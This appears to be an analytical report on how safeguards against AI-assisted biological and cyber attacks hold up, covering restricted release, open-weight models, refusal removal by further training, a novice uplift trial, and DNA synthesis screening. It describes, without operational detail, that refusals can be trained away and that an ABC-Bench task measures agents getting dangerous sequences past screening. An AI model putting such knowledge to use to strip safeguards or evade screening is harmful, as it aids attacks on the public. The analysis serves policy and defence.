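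Restricted release is the simplest safeguard and probably the strongest while it lasts. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen times to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. But restricted release also keeps most defenders from using the model, and in this case it didn't last long. By the autumn, every tier of Anthropic's verification scheme included newer Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid plan and a photo ID could apply for access and might get an answer in two days.

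In November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Separately, Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

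The pause does not shrink the current pool of people able to do serious harm, because Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other released models remain on sale. It could slow the pool's growth, especially if the next model would have been reliable enough for novices to use without expert help. How much it slows growth depends on what other companies sell in the meantime.

The effect of every safeguard in this chain depends on whether blocked attackers switch to another model, and on how good that model is. Suppose 100 would-be attackers each have a 40% chance of success with the best model, so 40 succeed. Safeguards then block 90 of them. If the blocked attackers give up, four attackers succeed, a fall of 90%. If 60 of the blocked attackers switch to a weaker model that gives them a 20% chance, another 12 succeed, for a total of 16 and a fall of 60%. If those 60 switch to a model as good as the original,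 another 24 succeed, for a total of 28 and a fall of 30%.

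## Open-weight models and the limits of control at the point of sale

A would-be attacker blocked by every commercial provider can still download an open-weight model. The developer never sees that person's prompts, and nobody can close an account, read a log or check an identity. The developer also can't recall a release that turns out to be dangerous, because copies remain wherever people have saved them.

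Users can remove the refusals built into a model they have downloaded. Developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting its parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which a little further training removed refusals, sometimes by accident when people adapted a model for harmless work. One skilled person can publish the altered copy, which lets many more people use a model without safeguards than could remove the safeguards themselves.

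Hardware is more of an obstacle, at least for the largest models. Beam, an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters. At one byte each, they need about 500 gigabytes of memory, many times what a laptop has, so most people would have to rent a powerful server or pay a company to host the model. A hosting company is a seller and could check its customers. Tse and colleagues see hosting companies and download sites as the main places left for such checks, but an attacker can look for the host that checks least.

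### Four to seven months behind

How much an open-weight model undermines commercial safeguards depends on how capable it is. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

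| Open-weight model | On short hacking tasks | On a simulated company network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with closed models 4 months older | Level with a closed model almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with a closed model 5 months older | Below a closed model 7 months older |

The network was The Last Ones, the 32-step range that Mythos Preview completed in April. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer ranges to compare. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used outside data to put the lag for AI in general at four to eight months. Neither figure is specific to biology.

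Even a short lag can leave open models far behind in ability when closed models are improving quickly. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open model would match April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

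Open models are also cheap enough to run many times. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run buys 71 DeepSeek runs. If each had a 3% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. This assumes that the attempts are independent; if a model always gets stuck at the same step, running it again doesn't help.

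Safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse, because free models later reach the same capability. In the example of 100 would-be attackers, 60 of those blocked switched to a weaker model that gave them a 20% chance of success, and 12 succeeded. Suppose the best closed model had been improving by four percentage points a month before it reached 40%. A free model five months behind would offer the 20% in the example, but one only two months behind would offer 32%, and 19 of the 60 would succeed. If the model that is five months behind keeps improving at the same rate, it will offer 40% in five months, however good the commercial safeguards are.

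The delay is still useful if defenders have the closed model first. They can use it to look for flaws and fix them before the same ability becomes available without safeguards.

### Judging a release by what it adds

Developers of open models usually defend a release by arguing that it adds little marginal risk. If a new model only matches others that anyone can download, withholding it protects nobody and deprives lawful users of its benefits. This argument is sound if the comparison is fair, but a closed model with strong safeguards is a poor comparison because most attackers can't use its full abilities.

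Reflection compared Beam mainly with 12 other open-weight models. It rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, meaning Beam did not materially add to the threat from comparable open models.

The biology results show how risk can rise even when every release passes this test. On 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61.0%, the highest of the 13 models, and GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%. That difference is well within chance, so Beam added nothing measurable. But all 13 models scored well above 31%, which is itself better than the median expert's score. Compared with experts, open models have made a large advance, although answering questions is much easier than doing the laboratory work.

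Suppose a rule lets developers release any model that enlarges the pool of people able to do serious harm by less than 10% compared with the best model already available. After ten releases that each add just under 10%, the pool is about 2.6 times its original size, and after 24 it is nearly ten times, even though every developer has followed the rule.

Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Such a review would reveal the growth, but a single developer could do little about it. Once rivals' models have passed a danger threshold, a company that holds back its own loses customers and prevents little misuse. A limit on the total would have to bind all developers, including those in other countries.

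### Twenty novices and a plan

Reflection also ran a human trial to help judge Beam's marginal risk. It gave 20 people with no scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored each plan against 14 criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
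| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Highest score | About 4 | 56 |
| Model's own score on the pathogen questions | 61% | 60% |
| Share of high-risk biology requests refused in a separate test | 65% | 36% or less |

One Kimi user accounts for most of the difference between the means. Without that person's 56 points, the Kimi group's mean would be about 1.1. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection itself describes Beam's safety advantage as slight.

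The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't establish the company's other conclusion, that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros suggest that most people with no scientific education can't produce a good plan in five hours even with a capable model. But if people using only the internet would all have scored zero, AI may have helped the person who scored 56 a great deal.

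That one score matters more to the size of the capable pool than either mean. If a model gave one novice in 20 a workable plan and did nothing for the other 19, the average would barely move, but a million users would include 50,000 people with such a plan. They would still face the laboratory work, at which most novices fail. Ten people per group are far too few to rule out such effects. None of the Beam users came close to 56, but even if 26% of similar people could, a group of ten would include none of them about 5% of the time.

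Judging by the pathogen questions, Beam and Kimi K3 have similar knowledge, but Beam refuses far more high-risk requests. If refusals explain any of Beam's lower scores, that part of its safety advantage would disappear once someone altered the model to remove them. A more informative trial would test Beam without its refusals and add a group using only the internet.

### The case for openness

Openness also brings benefits that closed models can't easily match. Outside researchers can inspect an open model's parameters, check its developer's claims and study how it works. Smaller companies can build on it without paying one of a few large firms or worrying that the supplier will withdraw it. People can adapt it to languages that big developers neglect. Hospitals and banks can run it on their own computers, so no supplier stores their data.

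Open-weight models also help defenders. A lone security tester who can't qualify for the higher tiers of trusted access can use an open model to check a client's systems. Whether such gains outweigh the help to attackers depends on how quickly defenders start using the models.

Tse and colleagues accept both sides of this argument and try to set conditions for release. They come from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in openness, as closed developers do in portraying it as reckless.

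The framework considers where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope with the harm. Developers should judge a model by the most dangerous thing a well-resourced user could make it do after altering it, not by how it behaves on release. A model whose abilities are tolerable behind a company's safeguards may therefore be too dangerous to release openly.

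The result puts each model in one of three zones. Developers can release green models in full. Yellow models call for restrictions, such as limiting access to vetted researchers, or a staged release. Developers suspend the release of red models. If a model turns out to be red after people have downloaded it, the only remaining options are defences elsewhere, such as hardening the systems attackers might target.

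Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users gained access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the full weights last. A staged release gives defenders a head start, but anyone can eventually download the model. The person who attacked South Korean banks that autumn used GLM-5.3, among other models.

The framework takes into account society's ability to cope, which raises another problem because that ability varies by country. A model could be acceptable in a country that screens DNA orders and patches software quickly, but not in one that does neither. People in both can download it, so its developer would have to consider the least prepared country or accept that people there will bear more of the risk.

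Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be the most durable protection available, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never had. But users can still supply the missing information themselves, and Righetti and colleagues found with Evo 2 that a coding agent can help a non-biologist partly undo this kind of protection.

### Checking orders for DNA

Controls outside the model work the same way whichever model an attacker uses. In biology, the best-developed control is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what each customer orders and who they are.

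The United States issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government's standards agency, NIST, will test the screening systems, a big improvement on letting suppliers vouch for their own.

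The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines will have to block jobs that an approved screening system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's institution. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027.

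Its biggest gap is that it doesn't cover private buyers. A supplier that sells only to them has no legal duty to screen and can undercut competitors that do. Two bills in Congress could close the gap. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter calling for such a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that other firms would run, but the manufacturers would be taking on duties themselves.

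Specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcome the policy but see other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could split purchases among suppliers so that none recognises the danger. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use and that researchers can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for all its new work.

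Foreign suppliers are outside American jurisdiction, but some may adopt the rules to keep American customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks this incentive, rather than diplomacy, may spread screening around the world. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

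### How well does screening work?

The case for screening depends more on where it occurs in the chain than on measured results. Conventional systems compare an order with known dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues warn that AI can now design sequences that look very different from these but have the same function, which such comparisons may miss.

One task in ABC-Bench, the set of tests for biology agents, measures this weakness by asking agents to get dangerous sequences past screening software. Reflection ran it on open-weight models and reported average scores of 46% for Kimi K3, the highest, and 28% for Beam. The test had only ten sequences, other AI models did the scoring, and nobody ordered any DNA, so the scores don't show how often a real supplier would accept such an order. They are still a good reason to test suppliers regularly. AI can also improve screening by helping to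 recognise unfamiliar designs.

The funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

Even if suppliers met both targets, many dangerous orders could get through. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of those recognise a dangerous one. A supplier picked at random would catch it 72% of the time. If refused buyers faced no consequences, a buyer who tried five suppliers would have an 81% chance of finding at least one that accepted. If suppliers reported every catch to the police, the first order alone would have a 72% chance of alerting them. Reporting, which the new American policy requires, may therefore matter as much as accuracy. Keeping buyers from knowing which suppliers are lax,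 another of Sentinel Bio's aims, may matter as much too.

Screening also matters more if laboratory work is easier than the trials with novices suggest. According to a recent analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, the barrier of hands-on skill is overstated, and leading models could accurately guide someone through making a live virus from commercially supplied DNA.

### Laboratories and datasets

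Checks can also take place in laboratories. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes an American policy from July that treats some research as too dangerous to pursue and requires institutions to assess and report high-risk work. This could catch a scientist who misuses a legitimate laboratory and who might well pass an identity check for AI users. It would do little to stop someone working in a private room with second-hand equipment.

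Cloud laboratories carry out experiments for remote customers, and their robots could enlarge the pool of people able to do serious biological harm by doing manual work for novices. But the businesses that run these laboratories know what they are making and for whom, and they can refuse a job. Righetti and colleagues recommend overseeing cloud laboratories as well as screening DNA orders.

The same team argues for restricting new datasets on dangerous viruses because data can be much harder to obtain than a model. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. Its training data took decades to collect and cost about $12 billion. As agents make programming cheaper, data may become the main obstacle to building a dangerous biological model.

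Restricting data works only if it is done before publication, and agents could help assemble new collections from facts scattered across public papers. Restrictions also slow honest virologists. One proposal would reduce this burden by restricting only the most worrying datasets, which would remain available to users with a verified identity and an approved purpose.

### Why hacking has fewer checkpoints

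An intruder needs no special materials, and stolen passwords and attack code can be copied for free. If the intruder runs an open model on a rented server, the only other party needed may be the server's owner, whose customers mostly do ordinary computing. No one in hacking is in the position of a DNA supplier, who can check each order against a list of known dangers.

Most of the remaining controls are at the target, such as fixing flaws, limiting what each account can reach and watching for intruders. These work whichever model the attacker uses, but a company that installs a fix mainly protects itself, whereas a DNA supplier that screens its orders protects everyone. Millions of organisations would have to secure their own systems separately, and attackers can choose the ones that haven't.

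Open models lag by four to seven months, and these organisations may not have time to fix all their known flaws before then. The median time to fully fix one is 43 days, but the median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 to deal with. If each flaw has a 90% chance of being fixed before an open model can exploit it, and the fixes are independent, only 19% of organisations with 16 flaws will have fixed them all. If the chance is 99%, 85% of them will have.

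Automatic updates come closest to a checkpoint, since one software maker can repair millions of computers at once. They help least where a failed update could stop a factory or hospital equipment, because the owners have good reason to test every change before installing it.
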